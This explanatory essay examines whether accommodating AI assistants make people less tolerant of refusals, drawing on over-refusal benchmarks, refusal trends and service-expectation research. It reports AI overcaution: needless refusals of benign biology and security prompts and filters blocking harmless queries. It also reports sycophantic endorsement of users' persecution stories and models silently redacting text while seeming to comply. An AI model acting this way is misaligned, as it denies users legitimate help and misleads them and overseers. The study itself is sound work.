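# How using accommodating AI assistants affects tolerance for refusals and friction

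## What is the claim, and how accommodating are AI assistants?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. They reply within seconds at any hour, seldom object, and usually do what the user asks. People also depend on doctors, teachers and officials, whose jobs include saying no. The worry is that someone who gets used to an assistant will become less willing to accept refusals, first from software and then from people in these jobs, and that the resulting pressure will weaken rules meant to prevent harm.

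In a hypothetical case, a man makes a dozen requests a day to his AI assistant. It rewrites his emails, explains his blood test and plans his holiday, and it refuses at most one request in a typical month. One Saturday he asks a pharmacist for the antibiotic that cleared up his sinus infection last year. He has no prescription, so the pharmacist refuses and tells him to see a doctor on Monday. He argues, asks for the manager, then goes home to look for a website that will sell him the pills.

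Customers did this long before chatbots existed. The claim is that using the assistant makes this customer push harder or give up later than he otherwise would, and that enough customers like him will eventually make pharmacists, or whoever writes their rules, give way. The claim has five steps.

1. Assistants accommodate. They do what users ask quickly, with few refusals, objections or demands.
2. Users come to expect this treatment.
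3. Users accept fewer refusals from AI. They complain, switch products or look for a way round sooner than they once did.
4. The expectation carries over to people, an effect known as spillover.
5. The pressure weakens safeguards, because developers, employers or officials remove obstacles that were preventing harm.

Each step can fail separately. The assistant may refuse more often than the argument assumes. The man may think of it as he thinks of a vending machine, and draw no conclusions about how people ought to treat him. He may expect instant help but not mind a chatbot's refusal, since he can easily switch to another. He may swear at the chatbot but stay polite at the counter. Or he may shout at the pharmacist, who is used to complaints, could lose their licence, and still refuses. If every step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about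 17% of the time. Users who put up with fewer refusals from AI could also cause harm more directly, by pushing developers to loosen the safeguards on AI itself.

### Refusals, friction and two kinds of habituation

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. The reason may be safety (the answer could help someone make a weapon), policy (the provider has a rule against reproducing copyrighted text) or lack of knowledge. Refusing for lack of knowledge often helps the user, because the alternative is an invented answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to refuse more often when a fact is harder to produce. For example, Gemini declined questions about lottery results more often than questions about basketball, which it answered more accurately.

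The stated reason for a refusal is a poor guide to the real one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China on the grounds that it was impractically long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judged responses by their actual content, because some models announce a refusal and then answer, while others promise an answer and never give it. Among the refusals of harmful requests that they collected from 16 models, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the provider's rules.

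Friction is anything that adds time, effort or disagreement between wanting something and getting it, including queues, forms and slow websites. Safety-motivated friction is friction added deliberately to prevent harm, such as a warning, an approval step, a waiting period or a refusal. At the pharmacy, the prescription rule is safety-motivated, unlike the queue. There would be little cause for concern if assistants only made people impatient with queues. The pharmacist is a human gatekeeper, meaning a person whose job includes saying no. The man's tolerance is the amount of refusal or friction he accepts before he complains, leaves or looks for a way round it.

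"Habituation" is the most confusing of these terms because people use it for two different processes. In psychology, it means that a response weakens as a stimulus repeats. Someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains, and someone who has clicked through fifty identical warnings stops reading them. People also use the word loosely to mean getting used to a level of treatment until it becomes the standard for judging the next encounter.

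The two processes can have opposite effects. Strict habituation requires many refusals and weakens the reaction to each one, while a shifted standard requires hardly any and strengthens the reaction to the rare refusal that occurs. The man at the pharmacy is an example of the shifted standard, and a programmer who approves every action an AI agent proposes without looking is an example of fading attention. Evidence for either process is very little help in judging the other, and an argument that switches between them has not established anything.

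### How to measure a needless refusal

A raw count of refusals in real conversations is a poor measure of how accommodating assistants are, because it mixes refusals that protect someone with refusals that protect nobody. Benchmarks of needless refusal address this by using a fixed set of requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that a well-calibrated model should answer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts share wording or subject matter with dangerous requests. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Testers give the model every prompt, classify each answer as a refusal or non-refusal, and report the share of safe prompts that the model refused. The unsafe prompts help testers identify a model that scores well by answering everything.

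*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines a model's over-refusal rate as P(refusal | harmless prompt) and its harmful compliance rate as P(unsafe output | toxic prompt). Across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model that refuses many harmless requests is not necessarily harder to misuse. On the OR-Bench benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe output for 11.7% of toxic ones. The rates for a small Qwen model were 0.8% and 0.16%. Single words seem to have triggered many of the needless refusals. Llama-3-8B declined to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and it also refused a user who had only said they were proud to be Jewish.

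The benchmark prompts are meant to trip models up, so a 20% rate on them does not mean that one in five everyday requests fails. Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods on the same answers. A search for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% when a judge assessed the whole answer, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then helps. The phrase search undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%, because that model's refusals begin in a more conversational tone.

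Refusals can also come from automatic filters, called classifiers, which providers place in front of the model to stop certain requests and sometimes behind it to stop certain answers. On a hard version of OR-Bench, the front filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The distinction matters a great deal for tracking trends in refusals, though users have little reason to care which component blocked a request.

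### Almost never, except on some subjects

Current assistants rarely refuse ordinary requests, even on delicate subjects. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 gives refusal rates for sensitive but appropriate requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, the consumer product, Fable 5.1 declined 0.34% of them, Opus 5 0.47% and Sonnet 5 1.54%. Through the programming interface, without the product's standing instructions, the rates were lower, and Fable 5.1's was zero.

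Refusal rates are just as low in medicine, the subject closest to the man with the sinus infection. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, collecting 3,600 responses per model. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two responses, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. These were benchmark questions, though, and nobody was trying to get round a prescription rule. Models respond less predictably to requests they arguably should decline. Li and colleagues used 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and the models declined 77% of them overall but 47% in the category of specialised advice. So the pharmacist is stricter than the assistant, although a pharmacist controls access to the pills, while a chatbot mostly just provides text.

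AI assistants are less accommodating when harmless requests look harmful. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, current models refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. XSTest has been public since 2023, and near-perfect scores on it are now weak evidence of how a model handles an awkward request it has not seen before.

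AI assistants' refusals in biology and computer security differ from those in other fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in sets of three, with the same task but different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. Because the task is the same, a model that helps with the receptor but refuses to help with the toxin must be responding to the perceived risk. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. In a 36-prompt subset, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. A biologist can therefore find the same assistant much less accommodating than a novelist does.

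Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model was capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, and that the company had not yet trained its filter to tell dangerous questions from innocent ones. The low refusal rates in the system card exclude these filters, which is a fairly large omission. When a question was blocked, the system passed it to an older, less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers met fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in a general index of useful work and refusals on close to 100% of biology and security questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback,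 which can also be true because most people do not ask about these subjects.

The setting can also affect how often a model refuses the same request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court might run on its own computers, and added a line to the prompt saying the work was for a supreme court. For Llama 3.1 8B in German, that line raised needless refusals from 13% to 54% on prompts that touched on violence, and from 6% to 59% on those that touched on sex. Qwen 3's rate stayed near zero with or without the line. Refusals can also reflect national context. In the test by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek's Chinese-made chatbot refused about 31% of the Wikipedia articles on politically sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

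For the purposes of the five-step chain, assistants accommodate most people most of the time. But what a given user has learned to expect depends on which product they use and what they use it for.

### Have refusals become rarer?

Developers now advertise low rates of needless refusal, and several comparisons between model generations show a decline. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models and found that false refusals had dropped to nearly zero in the newer Llama and Qwen releases, although Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma, up to 13% on one task. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It found that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, but a newer Qwen model refused somewhat more than the one before it.

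The best-known drop in refusals mostly reflects fewer objections to long articles. Dai and colleagues ran their 3,121 Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's models every two weeks in the summer of 2025, and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. But GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Taking those shares at face value, excluding the length complaints leaves refusal rates of about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. The count also excludes replies in which a model appears to comply but replaces or redacts passages without saying so, which Dai and colleagues found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5.

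Refusal rates also change sharply without announcement. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion articles to refusing 20% of them. If users form expectations from experience, some of them had quite inconsistent experiences of how often an assistant refuses.

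Refusals by the most capable models rose and then partly fell in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling benign protein-design requests from dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues found that the gap between its refusal rates on dangerous and benign prompts had shrunk by 65%, because it refused more benign requests without catching more dangerous ones. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 then cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so fewer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results triggered them. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate text-based environments, unintentionally set off Anthropic's security filters on a large scale. The filters stopped 80% of the items for Fable 5 and 41% for its successor, Fable 5.1, compared with 64% for Opus 5 and 41% for its successor, Opus 5.5. No other company's model in the test refused anything.

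Newer models do not always refuse less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) presents models with decisions under risk, some stated plainly and others set in a short story. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refused none of them. The newer Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the stories about AI systems and 33% of the stories about people, so many that the researchers dropped it from their analysis. The refusals seem to depend on the wording of the question, and the filter returns no reason for them.

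Models themselves therefore now rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. Refusals by filters depend on how dangerous the developer thinks its newest model is, and they have risen and fallen within a single year. The remaining refusals have also become less apologetic. Li and colleagues found an apology in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, and in 0% to 4% by early 2026.

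### Doing what users ask and agreeing with what they say

All the figures so far measure whether an assistant does what the user asks, not whether it agrees with the user. Too much agreement is called sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not that is warranted. An assistant can draft a resignation letter while warning that resigning is a mistake, which is compliance without agreement. It can also tell the man with the sinus infection that his reasoning is sound but decline to name a website that sells antibiotics without a prescription.

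The distinction matters for nearly all the evidence on how assistants affect people, because experiments often vary only how much the assistant agrees with the user. A typical experiment gives one group a flattering chatbot and another group a critical one, and both chatbots answer every question. A difference between the groups is evidence about how people respond to disagreement. Applying it to refusals also requires assuming that people who get used to being told they are right get used to getting their way.

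In real use, sycophancy and compliance often occur together. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, the assistant endorsed elaborate persecution stories with words like "CONFIRMED", which is sycophancy. In others, it wrote romantic messages on request, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and told the user how many hours to wait before sending the next one. That is compliance, and would be even if the assistant had criticised every line. Severe cases of the kind that worried the researchers were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

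Training can change how readily a model agrees without a matching change in how readily it complies. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models that became more sycophantic after training for a warmer tone. Refusals fell in one model but rose in another, which suggests that agreeing and complying are separate traits. In 14,000 responses to medical exam questions, a large Llama model's refusals fell from 633 to 50. A Mistral model given the same training went from 60 refusals to 91 on those questions, and from 14 to 147 on a trivia set. These counts are rough because they rely on stock phrases. When Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but more needless refusals on security-related programming tasks.

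## How does past experience set what people will accept?

The second step in the chain is that people come to expect the treatment an assistant gives them. Marketing researchers have studied how such expectations form for more than forty years, because hotels and insurers want to know why customers rate the same service differently. The researchers focused on paying customers and gave little thought to people who are refused something, for example by a pharmacist, so applying their models to refusals is partly analogy. The models do show how experience could lower tolerance, and how an assistant could lower it without changing what people consider normal treatment.

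### Satisfaction as a comparison

In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that customers' satisfaction depends on their expectations and on disconfirmation, the difference between those expectations and what they received. Disconfirmation is positive when the service is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Satisfaction then influences customers' attitudes and their intention to buy again. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination, and the results supported it for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

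In the model, the effect of a refusal depends on what the person expected. If a man asks a pharmacist for antibiotics thinking she might well say no, a refusal loses him little beyond the time it took to walk there. If he was certain he would get them, the same refusal is a large negative disconfirmation, meaning that the outcome falls far short of what he expected.

Higher expectations do not necessarily make people harder to please, because expectations enter the model twice. In the simplest linear version, S = aE + b(P − E), where S is satisfaction, E is the expected service, P is the service received, and a and b are positive weights. This simplifies to S = (a − b)E + bP. If the service stays the same, raising expectations lowers satisfaction only when b is larger than a. When a is larger, raising expectations increases satisfaction. The worry that accommodating AI will make people harder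 to please therefore depends on b being larger, which is far from obvious.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that a product description affected how people rated an AI model even after they had used it. They gave 162 people a GPT or Claude model and a product page that described it accurately, presented it as a better model or presented it as a worse one. The participants then used the model to make an image, draft a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, people who had read the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had read the deflated one. After using the model, the first group lowered their ratings and the second raised theirs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

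People's impressions of the model improved or worsened according to whether it had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales), while the quality of the finished work barely predicted their impressions. Yet people with inflated expectations still had a better opinion of the model at the end. The study covered only one session, and the expectations came from a product page. Expectations formed over months of daily use may have different effects.

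What a provider does also matters, whatever people expected. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (Tse and Wilton, 1988) reports a laboratory experiment in which performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectations and disconfirmation. According to a review of earlier work in *Cross-Category Variation in Customer Satisfaction and Retention*, the effect of quality is often the largest of the three. A refusal can therefore annoy someone who fully expected it, so not every patient's anger should be blamed on inflated expectations.

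### The lowest level people will accept

Oliver's model includes only one expectation, but people often hold several at once. Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman (1993) distinguish three in *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service*. Desired service is the level a customer hopes for and thinks the provider should offer, predicted service is the level they think likely, and adequate service is the lowest level they will accept. The range between adequate and desired service is the zone of tolerance. Someone renewing a passport may hope to reach the counter in ten minutes, think two hours more likely, and walk out only after three. Their zone of tolerance runs from ten minutes to three hours.

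As in Oliver's account, satisfaction comes from comparing the service with the prediction. People judge quality by comparing the service with the desired and adequate levels. The adequate level is the most relevant to when people complain, leave or look for a way round a refusal.

Zeithaml and colleagues propose that people with more experience of a service both desire and predict more of it (proposition 17). They also propose that the desired level changes slowly with experience, usually upwards, whereas the adequate level rises and falls readily with circumstances (proposition 5). Most of the change in the zone therefore comes from the adequate level, its lower edge. One customer told the researchers, "your expectations don't change but your tolerance changes".

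If AI raises desired service, the change should be gradual and hard to reverse. Faster web pages and parcel deliveries may have had a similar effect. Predictions can affect tolerance more quickly. When people predict better service, the lowest level they will accept rises and the zone of tolerance narrows (proposition 13). The man at the pharmacy could become less tolerant of a refusal just because he is used to hearing yes and expects to hear it again, even if he doesn't believe he deserves antibiotics on request.

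Other propositions concern the situation more than the person's history:

- Seeing alternatives raises the adequate level and narrows the zone (proposition 9). Doing the job oneself counts as an alternative, and the examples are lawn care and bookkeeping. Today many people would add asking an AI assistant.
- Causes beyond the provider's control lower the adequate level for a time and widen the zone (proposition 11). Customers forgive a slow insurer after a hurricane because everyone else is claiming too.
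- An emergency or an earlier mistake by the provider raises the adequate level (proposition 8), and so does the feeling of having done one's own part well (proposition 10).

Proposition 11 suggests that patients may accept a pharmacist's refusal more readily if the pharmacist cites the law than if the refusal is presented as a personal decision. However, the proposition is about temporary events, and a prescription rule is permanent. Proposition 10 suggests that a patient who has spent an hour discussing symptoms and treatments with an AI assistant may feel well prepared, and so be less tolerant of a doctor who starts again from the beginning. Both examples are extensions of the model rather than findings.

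AI assistants fit most easily into Zeithaml and colleagues' model as a source of past experience. In the model, people may draw on experience with the provider itself, with others in the same industry, or with "any service firm", such as a department store or a bank. If experience with a department store can shape what someone expects of a hotel, experience with an AI assistant might shape what they expect of a pharmacist. But the model does not specify how much weight people give to experience with unrelated services.

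The evidence behind the propositions is modest. Zeithaml and colleagues held 16 focus groups of about nine people each in five American cities. The participants were customers of eight firms in insurance, business equipment repair, truck rental, car repair and hotels. The researchers used the discussions and earlier literature to generate hypotheses, which they called for others to test.

A more basic difficulty is that these firms were all selling something, so falling short meant late or shoddy work. A pharmacist who refuses to hand over antibiotics may be doing the job well. The definition of desired service partly covers this case, because it includes what a provider should do. A patient who thinks pharmacists should turn away people without prescriptions already counts refusal as good service. Using an assistant would make that patient think worse of the pharmacist only if it changed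 this belief, and not just the patient's prediction of what the pharmacist will do.

Refusals are also less flexible than delays. A wait can stretch from twenty minutes to thirty, but a pharmacist either hands over the pills or does not. Zeithaml and colleagues suggest that when customers see a feature as either present or absent, the zone of tolerance may be zero, meaning that the desired and adequate levels are the same. If refusals work like that, many people never had much tolerance for them, so AI has less tolerance to erode here than it does with waiting.

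### How well has the zone of tolerance held up?

Later researchers have confirmed that people distinguish between what they want and what they will accept. *An exploratory study of a multi‐expectation framework for services* (Walker and Baker, 2000) found that consumers readily made this distinction. Their views of what a firm should offer stayed fairly stable, but what they considered acceptable changed with experience and differed between aspects of the service. This fits the idea that the minimum people will accept changes more than the level they want. *Diagnosing the zone of tolerance for hotel services* found that hotel guests also used both levels when they rated their stay.

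It is harder to show that the zone of tolerance affects how people respond. If it does, a small change in service within the zone should matter less than the same change outside it. *Estimating Zones of Tolerance in Perceived Service Quality and Perceived Service Value* (Liljander and Strandvik, 1993) describes the zone as a kind of inertia, in which people notice that a service has fallen short but do nothing about it yet. A straight-line model can't represent this inertia, because it assumes that every lost point of performance lowers satisfaction by the same amount.

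*A longitudinal study of the zone of tolerance* (2013) compared the two ideas on 699 observations from a training programme in the telecommunications industry. A model with separate slopes for different ranges of performance predicted changes in satisfaction significantly better than a single straight line. The study was meant to address how little empirical support there was for the zone of tolerance, which was by then a standard part of marketing theory. The result adds some support, but a single training programme is a weak basis for predictions about doctors.

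The evidence that experience raises expectations is weaker than it first looks. *Service Quality and Repeat Usage* (Engelland, Hopkins and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 230 students about their university careers services and reported that frequent users expected more. Use accounted for about 69% of the variation in expectations, which is a remarkably strong correlation. But the published statistics match a regression on nine data points, presumably averages for groups of students, and averaging hides most of the differences between individuals. The survey also took place at a single time, so students may have used the service more often because they already expected a lot from it.

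In *Managing Consumer Expectations of Services*, Kurtz and Clow (1993) asked 378 students and staff to rate what they expected of a restaurant they had never visited. They surveyed them again about three months later, by which time 212 had eaten there. Among people who had given the restaurant the top score of 7, it met about 53% of their individual expectations. Among those who had given it a 3, it met 82%. Part of the difference arises because nobody can give a rating above 7. High expectations also made people more likely to visit the restaurant (75% went, compared with 36% of the rest).

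Asking people afterwards what they had expected is unreliable. *A Longitudinal Study of the Stability of Consumer Expectations of Services* (Clow, Kurtz and Ozment, 1998) found that customers who had a bad meal recalled higher expectations than they had reported beforehand, while those who had a good meal recalled lower ones. The researchers suggest that people adjust the memory to justify their verdict. A patient whose doctor has just refused a request may therefore sincerely say they had expected better. If more patients become frustrated, surveys could show rising expectations even if what patients expect beforehand hasn't changed.

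### Rising standards for AI itself

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest test of whether people's standards rise. It avoids the memory problem because people judged AI answers right after reading them. The data are votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and then pick the better answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, which left 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

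For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. Throughout 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model in a pair won about as often as before. Voters could still tell which answer was better, but they were less willing to call either good enough.

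The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise does not seem to come only from sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. (The data identify voters by network address, which is imperfect because people share connections.) Harder questions are not a good explanation either, since harshness still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they must have picked up their standards elsewhere, presumably from other AI products or from what they had heard about them.

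The average model in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose slightly over that period, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Users' higher standards had offset most of the improvement in AI.

This is good evidence for the second step of the chain, though it concerns the quality of answers rather than refusals. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls for the prompts, answer length and whether a model had refused, the monthly rise was 1.59 points, so changes in the refusal rate do not explain it. They did not estimate whether voters became harsher about refusals in particular. It is also unclear from the votes whether people raised their standards or became better at spotting faults, since both would look the same.

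### A higher standard or another place to go

Chen and colleagues explain the trend by saying that people's standards rise as AI models in general improve. Proposition 9 of the service model offers a simpler explanation. By 2024 a voter who disliked both answers could open another tab and use something better, so there was less reason to settle for either. The votes are consistent with both explanations, and the same ambiguity affects nearly every claim that AI makes people less tolerant.

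In the first explanation, AI changes what feels normal. Experience raises the level of service people predict, the lowest level they will accept and, eventually, the level they desire. In the second, AI only gives people an alternative. Their idea of normal service stays the same, but they have less to lose by leaving. This doesn't require habituation in either sense. Someone who has never used an assistant but believes it would answer may walk out of a waiting room sooner than they would have ten years ago.

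The explanations make different predictions:

| | AI has changed the standard | AI is another place to go |
|---|---|---|
| When tolerance falls | Gradually, with use | As soon as the person knows about the alternative |
| If the assistant becomes unavailable | Tolerance stays low for a while | Tolerance recovers at once |
| Which refusals people resent more | Possibly any, including those AI cannot get round | Only those AI could help them get round |

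An experiment could test whether using an accommodating assistant changes people's standards or just gives them more options. Researchers would assign people to use an accommodating or a strict assistant for several weeks, then have a human refuse them something. Half of each group would have an assistant available afterwards. If only the earlier weeks affect how people react to the refusal, their standard has changed. If only the availability affects it, they are responding sensibly to having more options.

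The assistant cannot dispense antibiotics, so it is an alternative to the pharmacist only if it leads the man to someone who will sell them. It is a real alternative for advice, so people can more easily turn to it when a doctor declines to discuss a treatment than when a pharmacist refuses to sell a drug. If people became less tolerant of gatekeepers who control something nobody else can provide, such as a driving licence or a university grade, that would be stronger evidence that their standard had changed.

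In 2000, the marketing scholars Richard Oliver, who had proposed the disconfirmation model, and Roland Rust built a mathematical model of whether firms should delight their customers. Critics had warned that delight raises customers' expectations, making them harder to satisfy next time. In the model, this does happen and it hurts the firm, but competitors are hurt more because they lose customers to it.

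If customers partly forget past delights, this hurts a firm that could have drawn customers from its rivals but helps one that could not, because that firm can use the same delight again with the same effect. Rust and Oliver took their model's assumptions from the literature on customer satisfaction and worked out what follows from them. Yi and La (2004) found some support for the idea that customers update their expectations. In family restaurants, customers' revised expectations after a meal helped explain why satisfied customers intended to return.

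If the assistant is the delighting firm and the doctor is a competitor, the doctor's main loss in this model is patients who leave, which is an effect of having an alternative. To explain why a patient who stays would resent the doctor more because of the assistant, we must also assume that delight from one provider raises the standard for another.

### How much would experience with AI have to count?

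A small calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Let E be the percentage of requests a person predicts a provider will help with, and P the percentage it actually helps with. After each request the prediction moves part of the way towards experience:

E(t+1) = E(t) + k(P − E(t))

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast people learn. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality*, Boulding, Kalra and colleagues developed a similar but fuller model in which people combine their latest encounter with earlier beliefs about what will happen and what should happen. The formula with k includes only beliefs about what will happen.

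Suppose a new user predicts help with 70% of requests, the assistant helps with 98%, and k is 0.1. The first request moves the prediction by a tenth of the 28-point gap, to 72.8%. After n requests it is 98 − 28 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 88% after 10 requests and 97% after 30. The man in the pharmacy makes a dozen requests a day, so his prediction would reach 97% within three days.

Now suppose he asks a human for help. Before he ever used AI, he predicted that people would help 70% of the time. He gives his experience with the assistant a weight of w, where 0 means he ignores it and 1 means he judges people entirely by it. His standard for the human is then (1 − w) × 70 + w × 97, or 70 + 27w percent. The table compares this standard with a human who helps 80% of the time.

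| Weight on AI experience (w) | Standard for the human | Human's result against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10 points better |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 4.6 points better |
| 0.37 | 80% | About equal |
| 0.5 | 83.5% | 3.5 points worse |
| 1 | 97% | 17 points worse |

The human disappoints him only if w is above 10/27, or about 0.37. Learning speed hardly affects this threshold once he has used the assistant for a while. Even if his prediction for AI rose to 98%, the threshold would fall only to 0.36. So if w is small, an assistant can greatly change what someone expects of assistants within a week and still make no difference at the pharmacy.

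The threshold assumes that the human helps more often than the man predicted. If he had learned from experience that people help 80% of the time, his standard would be 80 + 17w, and any positive weight would leave the human short of it. With a weight of 0.1, though, the shortfall would be only 1.7 points, which he might not notice. If his zone of tolerance covers shortfalls of up to five points, the weight has to exceed 0.29 before he does anything about it.

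Under the formula, a single refusal also has a large effect on predictions. If each request is scored separately, as 100 for help and 0 for a refusal, one refusal lowers his prediction for the assistant from 97% to 87%, slightly below its level after ten requests. Real people may ignore one refusal or remember it for months. Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. This suggests that one good experience changes the standard very little and that 0.1 may be too high a value for k, though slower learning would only delay the effect.

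An average also doesn't show what people expect of particular requests. *What You Don't Know About Customer-Perceived Quality* argues that customers respond to the whole range of outcomes they think possible, and that models using a single expected level get some of their behaviour wrong. Two people may both predict that a pharmacist will help 80% of the time. If one thinks it is a matter of luck, while the other is sure the pharmacist will sell cough syrup but refuse antibiotics without a prescription, being refused antibiotics will surprise only the first person.

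### Do people keep separate standards?

The natural objection is that w is close to zero. People who take taxis do not usually resent buses for stopping, and people may likewise see an assistant and a pharmacist as so different that experience with one does not affect what they accept from the other.

Marketing research supports part of this objection. In *Modeling Consumer Satisfaction Processes Using Experience-Based Norms* (1983), Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins proposed that customers compare a brand with norms built from experience, rather than with a prediction for that brand. In *Expectations and Norms in Models of Consumer Satisfaction* (1987), the same researchers compared three standards, with measurements before and after use in three situations. The standards were the customer's prediction for the brand and two norms: the typical performance of similar brands (the product norm)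 and the performance of a leading or favourite brand. According to Zeithaml and colleagues, the two norms consistently explained satisfaction better than the prediction did.

People therefore carry standards from one provider to another, at least among providers they regard as similar. The size of w depends on which providers they group together. The assistant falls outside the category "pharmacists", but it belongs to "places I can ask about my sinuses" and may well be the favourite brand there. The same man could give AI a large weight when he judges a doctor's explanation and almost none when a pharmacist refuses him a drug.

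The line can also shift with the occasion. *Effects of Situation Involvement on Consumers' Use of Standards in Satisfaction/Dissatisfaction Processes* found that people compare a service with different products and brands depending on how involved they are in the situation. *Focal Brand Experience and Product-Based Norms as Moderators*, a longitudinal study of a professional service for businesses, found that some of the links that lead to satisfaction held regardless of customers' experience, while others depended on the type and extent of that experience. Using a single value of w for all people and all refusals is therefore a simplification.

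Some evidence suggests that experience with one kind of firm affects how people judge another. *One firm's loss is another's gain* (2014) examined how customers rate a firm that serves them just after a different firm has failed them, such as a hotel receiving a passenger let down by an airline. Customers could rate the second firm more favourably than if the first had not failed them. By the same logic, an excellent assistant might make the next provider look worse. But the study was about failures, and good experiences may not carry over in the same way. The second service also came straight after the first, so the result may reflect a brief contrast rather than a lasting change in customers' standards.

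Businesses often assume that w is high. An article in CXM, a trade publication on customer experience, describes "liquid expectations", in which someone who has just bought something from Amazon with one click finds a bank's loan forms intolerable. The article doesn't test this effect, and people already disliked loan forms before Amazon existed.

AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, allow a more direct comparison with humans. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) and *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), some users compared human partners with the AI and thought the humans fell short, although one who kept up both kinds of relationship thought this gave people a more realistic idea of what humans can do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested experimentally whether AI use affects how people see human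 interaction, and found a small effect on how much effort they expected a conversation with someone close to them to take. People can have the same conversations with an assistant as with friends and partners, which would explain why they compare them. They may be less likely to compare an assistant with a pharmacist deciding whether to release a drug, because the assistant doesn't do that job.

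## Did earlier conveniences make people less patient?

People got used to faster and easier services long before AI assistants existed. If getting used to better service lowers tolerance, broadband and fast food should already have lowered it. These cases can show whether that happened and whether people also became less tolerant in settings where service had not improved, but they can't settle how AI affects people.

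### How long people wait for a video

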